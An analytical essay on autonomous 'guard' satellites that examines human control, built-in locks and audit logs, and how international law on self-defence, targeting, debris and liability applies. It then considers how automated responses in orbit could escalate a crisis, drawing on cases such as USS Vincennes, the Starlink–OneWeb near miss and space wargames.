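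American diplomats later said at the United Nations that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020). The paper separates direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from control by design, which depends on whether people can trust how the machine will perform. The crew that fired on the Tornado had direct control, but a minute wasn't long enough for them to correct the badly drawn classification rule, which was a failure of design.

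### Locks

One proposal is to build in limits that an operator can't change under pressure. American nuclear weapons have had electronic locks since the 1960s, and a crew without the right code can't arm them. A guard satellite could have a similar built-in limit, such as a laser power supply too weak to damage a camera at the expected range. This would be a stronger limit than one set in software because a hacker couldn't edit it.

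Locks suit limits a machine can measure, such as power, number of shots and expiry. They can't enforce "hostile satellites only", because the guard has no instrument that measures hostility. Locks also make mistakes harder to fix. If a fixed distance limit is wrong, the owner can't visit the satellite to change it, and a limit the owner can change by radio is no longer really fixed. A reasonable compromise is to require codes from two separate authorities to loosen a limit, but let any operator tighten one.

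A more ambitious version checks each possible action against formal rules. The Space Review's essay on automated decisions in space cites published software that applies explicit legal constraints and returns a set of permitted options. This would help catch a plan that breaks a clear rule. It wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the rules permitted firing at a radar-homing missile and the error was in classifying the aircraft as one.

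### Can a log replace a decision?

The same essay recommends more detailed records, because current logs show what a system did but rarely what it considered. These records would include what the system observed, how confident it was, the options it considered and their scores, and the software version in use. The essay also recommends that contractors record the authority claimed for each decision. It rejects explanations that a second program writes afterwards, since these may sound plausible without being true.

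An engineer can make tampering obvious by adding to each log entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain of codes from that point on. If an outside body holds a copy of the latest code, the owner can't quietly rewrite the whole log either. But the codes protect only what the system recorded, so if an enemy fooled the guard's sensors, the log will preserve the false information.

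Records can help investigators establish what happened in an attack, but only afterwards, as the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 shows. The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, fired at it and killed all 290 people aboard. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data showed investigators that it had been climbing. CNAS attributes the error to overloaded human commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. This is plausible, since the correct altitude was already in the ship's system.

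A log can't replace a decision about an irreversible attack. It can make people more careful when they write the permission, because they know someone will read the log, and it can help them improve the next permission. Both benefits depend on an independent reviewer who can see secret files and withdraw the permission.

For evasion, and perhaps for brief dazzling, a weekly review could reasonably replace approval of each action. Most mistakes would do little harm, and the commander could correct the rules before the next one. After one harmless encounter with the servicing craft, for example, a reviewer might notice that docking software can trigger the guard. Ramming might leave no log to review. The collision would destroy the guard's log unless the guard had already sent the entries to the ground, which it can't do while an enemy is jamming its link.

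## What does international law require when no human approves the individual attack?

No treaty requires a human to approve each attack on a satellite. International law sets conditions for any use of force, and they are the same whether an officer launches the attack or a guard satellite acts on permission that a commander gave two months earlier. The state needs a legal ground for using force. In a war, its target and method must also be allowed by the law of armed conflict, and it has duties under the space treaties. Authorising an attack in advance raises legal difficulties because many of these conditions depend on the facts at the moment of the attack.

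Nobody has fought a war between satellites, so experts have had to work out much of the legal detail. The main recent attempt is the *Woomera Manual* (2024), which sets out 48 rules for peacetime, times of tension and armed conflict but binds no state. In Just Security's *Balancing State Security and Peace and Security in Outer Space*, Chris O'Meara of the University of Exeter praises the manual for leaving questions open where states' conduct does not settle them.

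### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The two exceptions are that the Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to follow the Charter in space too.

In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. A missile that destroys a military satellite probably qualifies. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the court did not rule out that mining a single warship could qualify. Ten minutes of jamming probably doesn't, unless it hides a missile launch. The United States rejects this distinction and holds that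 any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, so an American commander and a foreign court could disagree about the same incident.

In mid-October 2026, the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 shadowed ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite, for several days, at times coming within a few kilometres. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) reports that LeoLabs, which tracked the approach, said its data did not establish hostile intent. Following a satellite is not an armed attack, so on the public facts nobody had a right to use force against Cosmos 2612. If a guard satellite had been programmed to ram anything that stayed within 50 km, Cosmos 2612 would have met that condition for days.

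If Cosmos 2612 had damaged ICEYE-X36, it would also have been unclear which country could respond. The satellite belongs to the American arm of a Finnish company. Lawyers have not settled whether an attack on a satellite is an attack on the state that registered it, or how much the satellite's civilian or military use matters.

### Necessity and proportionality in self-defence

A victim of an armed attack may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate. O'Meara's *Self-defence in outer space* argues that these requirements restrict anti-satellite weapons more than most writers have noticed, because those writers have concentrated on the law of armed conflict.

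Necessity makes force a last resort, so a state may not use it if diplomacy, evasion or a mild cyber operation would stop the attack. Necessity also limits targets to military assets that belong to the attacker and are connected to the attack. Hitting an unrelated satellite would be punishment, which is not a lawful purpose.

Before firing back, the defender has to know who attacked. Launches from Earth are easy to detect, but lasers, jammers and weapon satellites are much harder to trace. The United Nations keeps a register of objects launched into space, but it doesn't record whether a satellite is military, and some satellites aren't on it. If a guard satellite that has lost contact with its operators fires back at the nearest unfamiliar satellite, and that satellite wasn't the attacker, the guard satellite's owner may have committed an armed attack against an innocent state, which could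 then defend itself.

Proportionality limits the total force a state may use to what its defence needs, and O'Meara also includes harm to civilians and other states in that assessment. He concludes that states should generally prefer jamming and other temporary methods, because debris can harm everyone in orbit.

O'Meara gives even stricter advice on satellites with several users. He advises states to avoid attacking them entirely and to target only satellites that the aggressor alone owns, operates or uses, that are exclusively military, and that have a factual link to the attack. A state that meets all these conditions will most likely comply with the necessity rule, but one that misses a condition has not necessarily broken the law. O'Meara concedes that the ICJ's Oil Platforms judgment leaves room for debate about what makes a target military, and no court has ruled on a satellite with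 mixed users.

He also infers that a state defending itself should generally choose targets on Earth. That makes sense when the alternative is physically destroying a satellite, but much less when it is jamming one, since bombing a control station would probably kill its staff.

Article 51 requires a state to report immediately to the Security Council what it has done in self-defence. O'Meara wants these reports to contain enough evidence for others to judge who was behind the original attack. If a machine responded to the attack, that evidence would have to come largely from its own records and from other sensors, so a guard satellite that sends no data to the ground before it rams its target leaves its government with a weak case.

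### Acting before the attack

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Some states and scholars read "if an armed attack occurs" literally and allow force only once the attack has begun. Others, including the United States, accept force against an imminent attack, and American rules of engagement define "imminent" broadly. Yoo (2020), in *Rules for the Heavens*, is more permissive about force in space than most academic writers. O'Meara's necessity argument applies under either view, because even a state that may strike first must have no reasonable alternative to force.

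This dispute strongly affects the case for automation. In the earlier example, the attacker approaches slowly and fires a projectile at the last moment. Under the literal reading, the defender may have to wait for the projectile, and by then only a machine could use force in time. The literal reading therefore provides the better argument for an automatic weapon, even though it looks more restrained. The broader reading better supports keeping a person in charge, because a person could act during the approach.

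Under a middle position, an attack begins once the attacker is irrevocably committed to it. This test works for a missile, which commits the attacker at launch, but hardly helps with a slow satellite that can turn aside until the last minute.

A state that has suffered an unlawful act short of an armed attack can still take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop. They must not involve force. UNIDIR's *Outer Space & Use of Force* (2024) covers such responses separately from self-defence. Brief dazzling seems to qualify, because it is temporary and probably isn't force. But a countermeasure is lawful only in response to an unlawful act, and no general rule forbids one satellite from flying near another. In peacetime, a guard satellite that dazzles a lost servicing craft may therefore break the law. This leaves the legal basis for dazzling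 uncertain, even though it seemed the safest action to delegate to a machine.

### Satellites that serve armies and civilians

Once an armed conflict exists, the law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, whoever started it. Its central rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

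Most of these rules cover only an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Ramming a satellite is clearly an attack, and burning out its camera probably is. Brief jamming probably isn't, although a general duty to take care to spare civilians would still apply. Kuplic and Sawmiller list deciding what counts as an attack among the main difficulties in applying the law to space, along with telling military satellites from civilian and neutral ones.

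**Distinction** means attacking only military objectives. A satellite qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Ownership doesn't matter, so a commercial satellite that carries an army's orders can be a lawful target even if it also carries civilian communications.

Stanford Law School's *How Silicon Valley's Satellites Can Be Targeted* (2025) applies this test to the Starlink satellites that Ukraine's military uses and finds that they meet it, so Russia could lawfully disable or destroy them in some circumstances, after a careful proportionality assessment. O'Meara, by contrast, calls Russia's public warning that commercial satellites could become legitimate targets "deeply problematic".

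O'Meara's view and the Stanford reasoning can both be right, because the right to self-defence and the lawfulness of a target are separate questions. A Starlink satellite may be a lawful target under the law of armed conflict even though Russia, having invaded Ukraine, has no right of self-defence to rely on. The two views do lead to different results for a state that is defending itself. Under O'Meara's view, it should not attack mixed-use satellites, while under the Stanford reasoning, it could consider an attack and weigh the civilian harm.

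The advantage from attacking a single Starlink satellite is also doubtful. Another one soon passes overhead, so an attacker would have to disable many before troops noticed a difference, and each collision would add debris. Jamming the Ukrainian army's terminals near the front might achieve more.

For each attack, **proportionality** forbids civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. This differs from proportionality in self-defence. Even an attack on an uncrewed satellite may kill people, for example if ambulances lose their communications. It's less clear whether the loss of a service counts when nobody suffers physical harm, though slow internet probably doesn't.

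The principle of **precautions** requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose methods that minimise civilian harm. If a jammer would give the same advantage as a ramming satellite, the duty to minimise harm strongly favours the jammer. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

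### Counting debris

Debris is hard to fit into this assessment because the harm is spread over years and may fall on countries with no part in the war. Suppose that ramming a satellite leaves 1,000 fragments, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a working satellite in a given year. If the fragments burn up after a year, the expected loss is a hundredth of a satellite. If they stay in orbit for 50 years, it is half a satellite, not counting damage from the debris those collisions would create.

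The numbers are invented, but the fifty-fold difference depends only on how long the debris stays in orbit. Most fragments fall quickly from 300 km but stay practically forever in geostationary orbit. The same ramming attack could therefore be proportionate at 300 km and excessive in geostationary orbit.

No rule specifies how many years ahead an attacker must look. The better view is that foreseeable collisions count, with less weight the more uncertain they are. A lawyer could argue that a possible collision in 2060 is too remote to count, but an attacker who knows that the debris will last for decades can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Software could calculate the expected damage well, but it couldn't establish how much that damage matters compared with a military advantage.

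### What a commander can settle beforehand

Lawyers and planners can do a lot of this work before a war. The table separates it from the checks that a person or machine must make at the time of an attack.

| Legal question | Possible beforehand | Needs current facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a right of self-defence? | Define which acts would count as an armed attack | Has one happened, who did it, and would something milder stop it? |
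| Is the satellite a military objective? | List named satellites and what they do | Does the enemy's military still use it, and would disabling it help today? |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Model the debris, find out who uses the satellite, set a maximum | Who depends on it now, and what is the military advantage worth? |
| Has the attacker taken precautions? | Choose the mildest effective weapon, set conditions for stopping | Is this the right satellite, and has anything changed? |

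The entries in the right-hand column go out of date at different rates. A reconnaissance satellite that belongs to an enemy's army will still be military next month, but a commercial satellite may stop carrying military messages within days if a contract ends. The army's satellite can therefore reasonably stay on a target list for several weeks, while the commercial satellite's use needs to be checked again shortly before each attack.

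### Can software meet these duties?

The argument that an attack can be lawful without individual human approval starts from the view, held by the US government and many military lawyers, that these legal duties fall on people. A missile need not be able to assess proportionality, but the person who launches it must have good reason to expect a lawful result. Commanders already make such judgments minutes before artillery shells land and hours before some cruise missiles arrive. This practice is in some ways easy to extend to orbit, because satellites have no crowds around them, follow predictable paths and are mostly listed in catalogues. Software may also verify a target better than a frightened crew, as the *Vincennes* case suggests.

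The case for "no" relies on the wording about circumstances at the time. A machine that attacks in May using an assessment made in March is not assessing the circumstances in May unless it has the current facts and can weigh them. The duty to cancel is a second difficulty, because the treaty refers to facts that "become apparent", so somebody has to be in a position to notice them. Finally, deciding whether harm is "excessive" requires comparing unlike things, and lawyers usually judge it by what a reasonable commander would have decided.

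A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that the enemy will probably jam its link has chosen to do without the chance to cancel the attack, and has to justify that choice from the start. In that case, it is a weak defence for supporters of automation to reply that the protocol requires only feasible precautions and that nobody can feasibly cancel an attack through a jammed link.

Whether a commander can lawfully authorise attacks in advance depends largely on how much the permission leaves the software to decide. A commander at war could probably lawfully let a guard satellite dazzle three named military satellites over the next two days, because the commander has made every important judgment and the software only has to recognise the targets. If the permission covers anything that comes within 50 km over the next year, no person has judged any target. The software would have to decide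 who is attacking, whether the object is military and whether the military advantage justifies the expected civilian harm. Current law doesn't explicitly ban such a permission, but it's hard to see how the commander could show that the legal conditions for an attack were met.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but Pentagon policy requires its own legal reviews, including those in Directive 3000.09.

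Reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon and whether its user can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. A nuclear weapon in orbit would fail because the Outer Space Treaty bans it, while a guard satellite that rams other spacecraft would probably pass because its user can aim it.

They may also have to consider the 1977 convention on environmental modification, which bans hostile techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Ricci Bitti (2025), in *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)*, points out that the convention extends to outer space. But it probably doesn't cover ordinary debris, because it concerns the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, and a collision between two satellites isn't a natural process.

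For an ordinary weapon, the legal review covers the design and leaves the commander to judge each attack. With an autonomous weapon, part of that judgment is built into the software, so the lawyers have to examine how it picks targets and how often it is wrong. A low false-alarm rate is difficult to prove, and that is therefore a legal problem as well as an engineering one.

Some dangerous spacecraft may never get a weapons review because nobody classes them as weapons. Massingham and Stephens, in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, recommend that states closely assess autonomous space systems before launch even where Article 36 doesn't formally apply. This is sensible for a servicing craft with a robotic arm, which could wreck a satellite if its software locked on to the wrong one. But each state does its own reviews, usually in secret, and outsiders can't check them.

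### What the space treaties add

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional weapons, so a jammer, a laser or an interceptor may go into orbit whether or not it selects its own targets. The article also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for "peaceful purposes". According to Mercado (2025), most scholars and space powers take "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, which allows self-defence. The American weapons in orbit are therefore probably lawful to keep there, unless they are weapons of mass destruction. In *Space weapon deployment could signal ‘watering down’ of law*, Alexander Simmonds, a space lawyer at the University of Dundee, nevertheless warned of a "watering down" of the law.

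Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. Article VII makes a state that launches an object, arranges the launch or provides the site liable for damage the object does to other states. The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out two standards:

- **On the ground or to aircraft in flight**, the launching state pays whether or not anyone was at fault. The Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite fell there in 1978.
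- **In space**, it pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. In 2009 an American commercial satellite and a dead Russian one collided, and neither country made a claim under the convention.

The second standard would be hard to apply to the guard satellite. Suppose the guard blinds the lost servicing craft from the earlier example, the craft hits the communications satellite, and a fragment later destroys a third country's weather satellite. The servicing company's software was at fault for following the wrong satellite, and the guard was arguably at fault for blinding a spacecraft that was trying to brake. The convention lets the third country claim full compensation from either state whose object was in the collision, if one of them was at fault. But the third country would have to prove the fault, and the best evidence would be in the guard's secret military records.

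The convention applies to physical damage caused by a "space object", so it probably doesn't cover damage from a ground-based laser or the income a company loses when someone jams its satellite. The victim would have to rely on the general law of state responsibility, which has no claims procedure designed for space.

### Does consultation assume human speed?

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to hold "appropriate international consultations" before any space activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful activities. In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025), who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, argues that this duty implicitly assumes decisions are made at human speed, which is no longer true for automated satellites. Ormsbee notes that SpaceX satellites made tens of thousands of automatic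 avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024. That is more than a hundred a day, too many for diplomats to discuss individually.

The treaty doesn't require states to consult at machine speed. Its duty to consult covers an activity or experiment "planned" by a state or its nationals, and a state usually plans the satellite and its rules of behaviour months before any particular manoeuvre. A government that intends to deploy a guard satellite programmed to dazzle others that come too close could therefore consult states with satellites nearby before launch, and its main reason not to would be secrecy.

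One of Ormsbee's examples also suggests that people often have time to intervene. In 2021, automatic systems detected a possible collision between a SpaceX Starlink satellite and one belonging to OneWeb, another internet company. By OneWeb's account, the two companies' engineers talked, and SpaceX switched off its satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer around it. SpaceX disputed that it had been a near miss. Neither company could predict what the other's software would do, a problem they could have settled beforehand.

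States avoid consulting under Article IX mostly because its threshold is vague, rather than because they lack time. The United States had weeks before it shot down USA-193 in 2008, and it told other countries about the plan, but a White House official said the shot didn't meet the threshold for consultation.

The duty to consult under Article IX may also not apply to weapons in the way Ormsbee assumes. Listner traces it to Project West Ford, an American military experiment of the early 1960s that put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. He reads the article as fundamentally about preserving space for scientific research. That history explains why the drafters wanted consultation, but the text covers the peaceful "exploration and use" of space, which is broader than science. The duty could therefore apply to the automatic dazzling of a commercial inspection craft.

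Ormsbee is more convincing about the remedy. He proposes that satellites instantly exchange their planned movements, that operators disclose how far they rely on automation, and that there be liability for later damage from debris. The exchanges would make satellites much less likely to dodge into each other. They wouldn't settle whether an approach was hostile, because an attacker would send a false plan. Ormsbee would enforce the rules mainly through American launch and radio licences for companies, which wouldn't cover the Space Force's own satellites.

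### Is there a legal vacuum?

Ricci Bitti argues that the lack of binding rules allows states to develop autonomous anti-satellite weapons outside direct human control. He asks who is responsible for an algorithm's mistake in orbit, and what standard anyone could use to judge necessity or proportionality there.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons in space, but the UN Charter, the law of armed conflict and the space treaties apply to them as they do to any other weapon, so calling this a legal "vacuum" overstates the problem. There is still no agreement on how to apply the vague terms in these laws, and no reliable way to enforce them. The *Woomera Manual* helps with applying the terms but not with enforcement. O'Meara finds the manual detailed on what counts as an armed attack but relatively brief on how necessity and proportionality limit the response. He also worries that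 its division into phases may suggest that the limits on self-defence end once a war starts, although they apply throughout it. That misunderstanding would be serious for a machine that will act long after the war has begun.

In *The United States Has Space Weapons* (2026), Matthew King, a fellow at the Mitchell Institute, sees an opportunity for American leaders to shape space warfare by moving beyond the current legal framework to a more holistic approach. Policy can usefully be stricter than the law, for instance by forbidding automatic attacks on missile-warning satellites. But it can't release anyone from a legal duty, so a holistic approach would have to add to the existing framework.

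### Who answers for the machine

It is fairly clear that a state is responsible for what its military satellites do. Under the 1907 Hague Convention and Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and a guard satellite is military equipment that one of those members switched on. Massingham and Stephens think it remains unclear how state responsibility would work for an autonomous weapon. Their doubt makes more sense when the question is whether a malfunction breaks a particular rule than when it is which state is responsible.

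An honest mistake probably wouldn't excuse the state. In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ called the necessity requirement in self-defence "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. If the guard rams the lost servicing craft because the craft's track looked hostile, the guard's owner has used force against a satellite that wasn't attacking anyone.

A state is normally responsible for a private group's use of force only if it had "effective control" of the operation. For private spacecraft, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty seems to set a much lower threshold, because it covers companies' activities in general. Massingham and Stephens point out that, perversely, if a company's satellite malfunctioned and hit another country's, the company's home state could be accused of using force it had not known about.

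According to a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the law of armed conflict doesn't apply to situations that result from a mistake. Massingham and Stephens think this might mean that a satellite's mistaken attack would not put the two countries at war, though the state responsible might still owe compensation. But they note that if a government approved a satellite with no fail-safe, the mistake may lie in that approval, which weakens the argument. No state has yet had to argue the point.

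Individual guilt is much harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. A commander who orders a guard to ram a satellite she knows is purely civilian has both, and can't blame the machine. But it's more likely that several people each contribute a little to a mistake. The programmer might use training data that leaves out a new type of servicing craft, the testers might never try one, the commander might trust the tests, and the operator might have no link to the guard. None of them would have intended to hit a civilian satellite. Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes they failed to prevent, but that rule doesn't help much here because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one.

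A military court could still punish negligence, for example if the commander ignored a warning about the training data. But the US Navy punished nobody after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, even though a human made the decision, the captain was known and the order was recorded. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

Massingham and Stephens suggest adding collective or "team" responsibility to the existing kinds, so that an organisation has to deal with its errors without singling out one person for blame. This would suit a failure spread over programmers, testers and officers, but it could let everyone off lightly unless the state still pays and whoever signs the permission remains answerable for what it allows. They also recommend stricter domestic laws on launching autonomous devices, and talks between armed forces to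 agree on safe zones and on how to interpret each other's intentions.

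## Could automated action in orbit start or widen a war?

A guard satellite that attacks the wrong satellite could plausibly start a crisis or make one worse. It is less likely to start a war by itself, because people would still have to decide whether to use the next weapons on Earth. The argument that it might has four premises:

1. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces.
2. A government may take an attack on such a satellite as preparation for a nuclear strike.
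3. A machine may attack because of a false alarm.
4. The other side may respond before anyone can explain the mistake.

### Satellites that serve nuclear and conventional forces

The overlap between nuclear and conventional roles is well documented for the United States. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites watched only for nuclear-armed missiles. They have since taken on conventional jobs, such as helping to trigger the defences that intercept non-nuclear missiles, according to James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. A country that wants its non-nuclear missiles to get through therefore has a good reason to attack the satellites, even if it is not planning a nuclear strike.

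The satellites that warn of nuclear attack now have other uses too, so an enemy might blind them for a reason other than preparing a nuclear strike. War on the Rocks points out that this should make a nuclear response less reasonable. That's logical, but a president may have only minutes to judge why the enemy attacked. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

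Secure World Foundation's *Space Crisis Dynamics and Uncertainty Tabletop Exercise Summary Report* (2017) gives some evidence of how people might react to an attack on their satellites. In November 2016 the foundation and CSIS divided 18 people from government, industry and academia into four teams, each playing a fictional country. In one scenario the Red team launched a cyberattack on Yellow's military communications satellites, which carried its nuclear orders. The attack failed. Yellow's players said afterwards that if it had worked, they would have put their nuclear weapons on high alert. They would probably have done the same after an attack on ordinary communications satellites, because the same method might have worked on the nuclear ones.

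A government on high alert is still far from launching its missiles. If its missile submarines would survive a first strike, it can wait for more information, and *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on such forces.

### False alarms and fast responses

The false-alarm premise is easy to accept because even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms in peacetime. People often support it with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a computer analysing satellite data reported an American missile launch. Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false (World Economic Forum, 2018).

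The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Petrov's job was to report launches, not to order retaliation. But he doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, and a guard satellite would lack that kind of context.

The last premise, that the response would come too fast for an explanation, is the most doubtful. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons causes unwanted escalation. Two satellites could disable each other in seconds or minutes, but governments would still have time to talk before anyone used weapons on Earth, unless they had automated those weapons too. They would have poor information, though, and perhaps one fewer warning satellite.

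All of this becomes more likely in a crisis. Suppose a guard attacks by mistake in peacetime, and three things each have a 1 in 10 chance: the guard hits a satellite with a nuclear role, the owner then fears a nuclear strike, and the owner responds before hearing an explanation. The chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. In a crisis, when satellites gather around important targets and governments expect the worst, each chance might rise to 1 in 2, which would make the chance of all three 1 in 8. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long peacetime record without trouble would be poor evidence of safety in a crisis.

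### When two guards react to each other

Suppose country A keeps a guard satellite beside a geostationary satellite that carries both nuclear orders and routine military messages. During a crisis, country B sends a satellite to inspect it, along with a guard satellite. Each country has written rules that seem defensive. A's rules allow its guard to dazzle a satellite that keeps following after two evasive manoeuvres, and to ram a satellite that jams the guard. B's rules allow its guard to jam any satellite that dazzles B's inspection satellite.

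1. The inspection satellite follows two dodges because its software is trying to keep the target in view. A's guard dazzles its camera.
2. Within a second, B's guard jams the radio link of A's guard. The jamming also disrupts the communications satellite, which uses a nearby frequency.
3. A's guard can no longer reach its operators. It sets off at 10 metres per second to ram B's guard, 5 km away.
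4. The guards collide 500 seconds later. A's government has been unable to use a nuclear communications satellite for more than eight minutes, and there is now debris around it.

Eight minutes is long enough for a person to act, but A's operators can't contact their guard. B's operators could stop the jamming, but they see a satellite coming straight at theirs and will probably conclude that the jamming was justified.

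This chain would break if a guard were barred from automatically using a weapon in response to jamming or dazzling, and could only move away and report. Either country could prevent the collision by adopting this limit without the other's agreement. If only B adopted it, the exchange would end after the first dazzling. If only A adopted it, the exchange would end with the jamming, which B's operators can switch off. However, a real attacker could jam a guard first and then approach with less to fear.

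Human players faced a similar situation in the 2016 exercise. The Blue team had sent an inspection satellite close to one of Yellow's missile-warning satellites. Both satellites then had trouble with their command links, but each team knew only about its own. Blue moved its inspection satellites away because it worried that a collision near a nuclear warning system would escalate the crisis. Software that reacted only to the interference would have had no basis for moving them. However, Yellow attempted cyberattacks in the same round, and its ally Orange later raided Blue's tracking stations against Yellow's wishes.

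### Starlink and OneWeb in April 2021

No public case involves two armed satellites reacting to each other. The closest civilian case occurred in 2021, when a new OneWeb satellite climbed past Starlink-1546. Only the Starlink satellite could avoid collisions by itself. According to an order by the FCC, the American communications regulator, a computer on each Starlink satellite combines its own position readings with data from the ground to calculate whether to move, then carries out any manoeuvre. OneWeb needed more time to plan and coordinate its manoeuvres.

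The companies disagreed about the danger. SpaceNews reported OneWeb as saying that on 30 March the US Space Force predicted a pass within about 60 metres, with a 1.3 per cent chance of collision. In a letter to the FCC, SpaceX's director of satellite policy, Goldman (2021), wrote that the risk was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 while the companies were talking, and that OneWeb had admitted its own data understated the uncertainty about its satellite's position.

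By SpaceX's account, OneWeb emailed on 1 April and got an answer within minutes. On a call the next day, SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually, and both companies agreed to wait for better data. On a second call, less than two hours later, OneWeb decided it couldn't wait any longer and would move its own satellite. It asked SpaceX to turn off the automatic system on Starlink-1546, which SpaceX did. OneWeb's satellite manoeuvred about 16 hours after that call, and the two satellites passed more than a kilometre apart.

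Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, had given the Wall Street Journal a different account. He said that SpaceX said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, and so switched the system off. SpaceX called this "demonstrably inaccurate" and wrote that OneWeb had offered to retract it. OneWeb denied the offer in its own filing the next day and stood by its story, but praised the exchange between the engineers as "outstanding". In both accounts, SpaceX turned the software off, and OneWeb then moved its satellite knowing that SpaceX's would not move.

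Five companies, including OneWeb, complained to the FCC that they knew too little about how SpaceX's system worked. The commission saw no specific concern that needed further inquiry, but it urged the operators to talk to each other in good faith and required SpaceX to report twice a year on its avoidance manoeuvres. The Independent's *Elon Musk's SpaceX 'close call' crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious* quoted McLaughlin's complaint that having an automated system isn't enough, because the other operator "won't understand what yours is trying to do".

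The companies in this case had two days, shared data and a working telephone line. The owners of two military guards might have none of these, and neither would want to switch its guard off at the other's request.

A rule about which satellite moves would help prevent collisions. In 2019 the European Space Agency steered its Aeolus satellite around a Starlink satellite after a paging fault kept SpaceX's staff from seeing that the risk had risen. SpaceX's silence didn't trouble the agency, because it already knew that the Starlink satellite would stay put. "Only one needs to take action", one of the agency's staff said, according to Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email*. NASA and SpaceX have since agreed that Starlink satellites will keep out of the way of NASA's spacecraft.

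### Does a weak defence invite attack?

Supporters of guard satellites reply that doing nothing is also dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Countering Russian escalation in space* (2026) calls the United States "unacceptably vulnerable" to such escalation. If an attacker expects to disable important satellites before anyone responds, it has a reason to strike early.

Sokolski (2022), who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, supports this reply with a 2021 wargame. Officials and outside experts played the United States, China, and American allies including Japan in a crisis over Taiwan. The China team moved ten servicing satellites, which could also grab or disable other spacecraft, within reach of American nuclear command satellites. The American team sent escorts and used its X-37B space plane to threaten China's nuclear command satellites, which put both countries'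 nuclear communications at risk.

In another of the centre's games, the crisis escalated even though the United States had no guards to protect a commercial satellite. After the satellite went dead, the president approved a covert cyberattack that disabled a Chinese satellite, and China immediately blamed Washington, according to SpaceNews.

Both games support putting guards in place early, but neither supports letting them fire by themselves. Sokolski prefers guards that gently push intruders away, which is milder than ramming, but an owner who sees a foreign satellite touch its own may not recognise the contact as gentle.

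A better argument for automation is that a machine limited to harmless actions could calm a crisis. If a satellite can reliably dodge an attack, its owner has less reason to attack first and more time to find out what is happening. This argument is convincing for evasion but much less so for jamming. In the 2016 exercise, Blue's players thought their jamming and dazzling were less escalatory because the effects were reversible. But after an earlier scenario, Yellow's players had said they would probably treat such attacks like permanent ones, because the attacks could come at any time and they could no longer depend on the satellites.

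In another scenario, Blue tried to dazzle two of Yellow's satellites but blinded them instead. Yellow fired cruise missiles at the airbase that supported the laser. Chang argues that a norm favouring reversible attacks would make it clearer that irreversible ones deserve a stronger response, but this works only if both sides agree on which attacks are reversible.

Satellites also have no crews, which may make states less likely to retaliate when they lose one. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) gave teams of national security professionals scenarios in which an enemy had shot down an American aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that the aircraft was randomly described as a drone or as crewed. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, every team proposed a retaliatory strike when the aircraft was crewed, and none did when it was a drone. But Lin-Greenberg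 warns that leaders may start more confrontations when they aren't risking crews.

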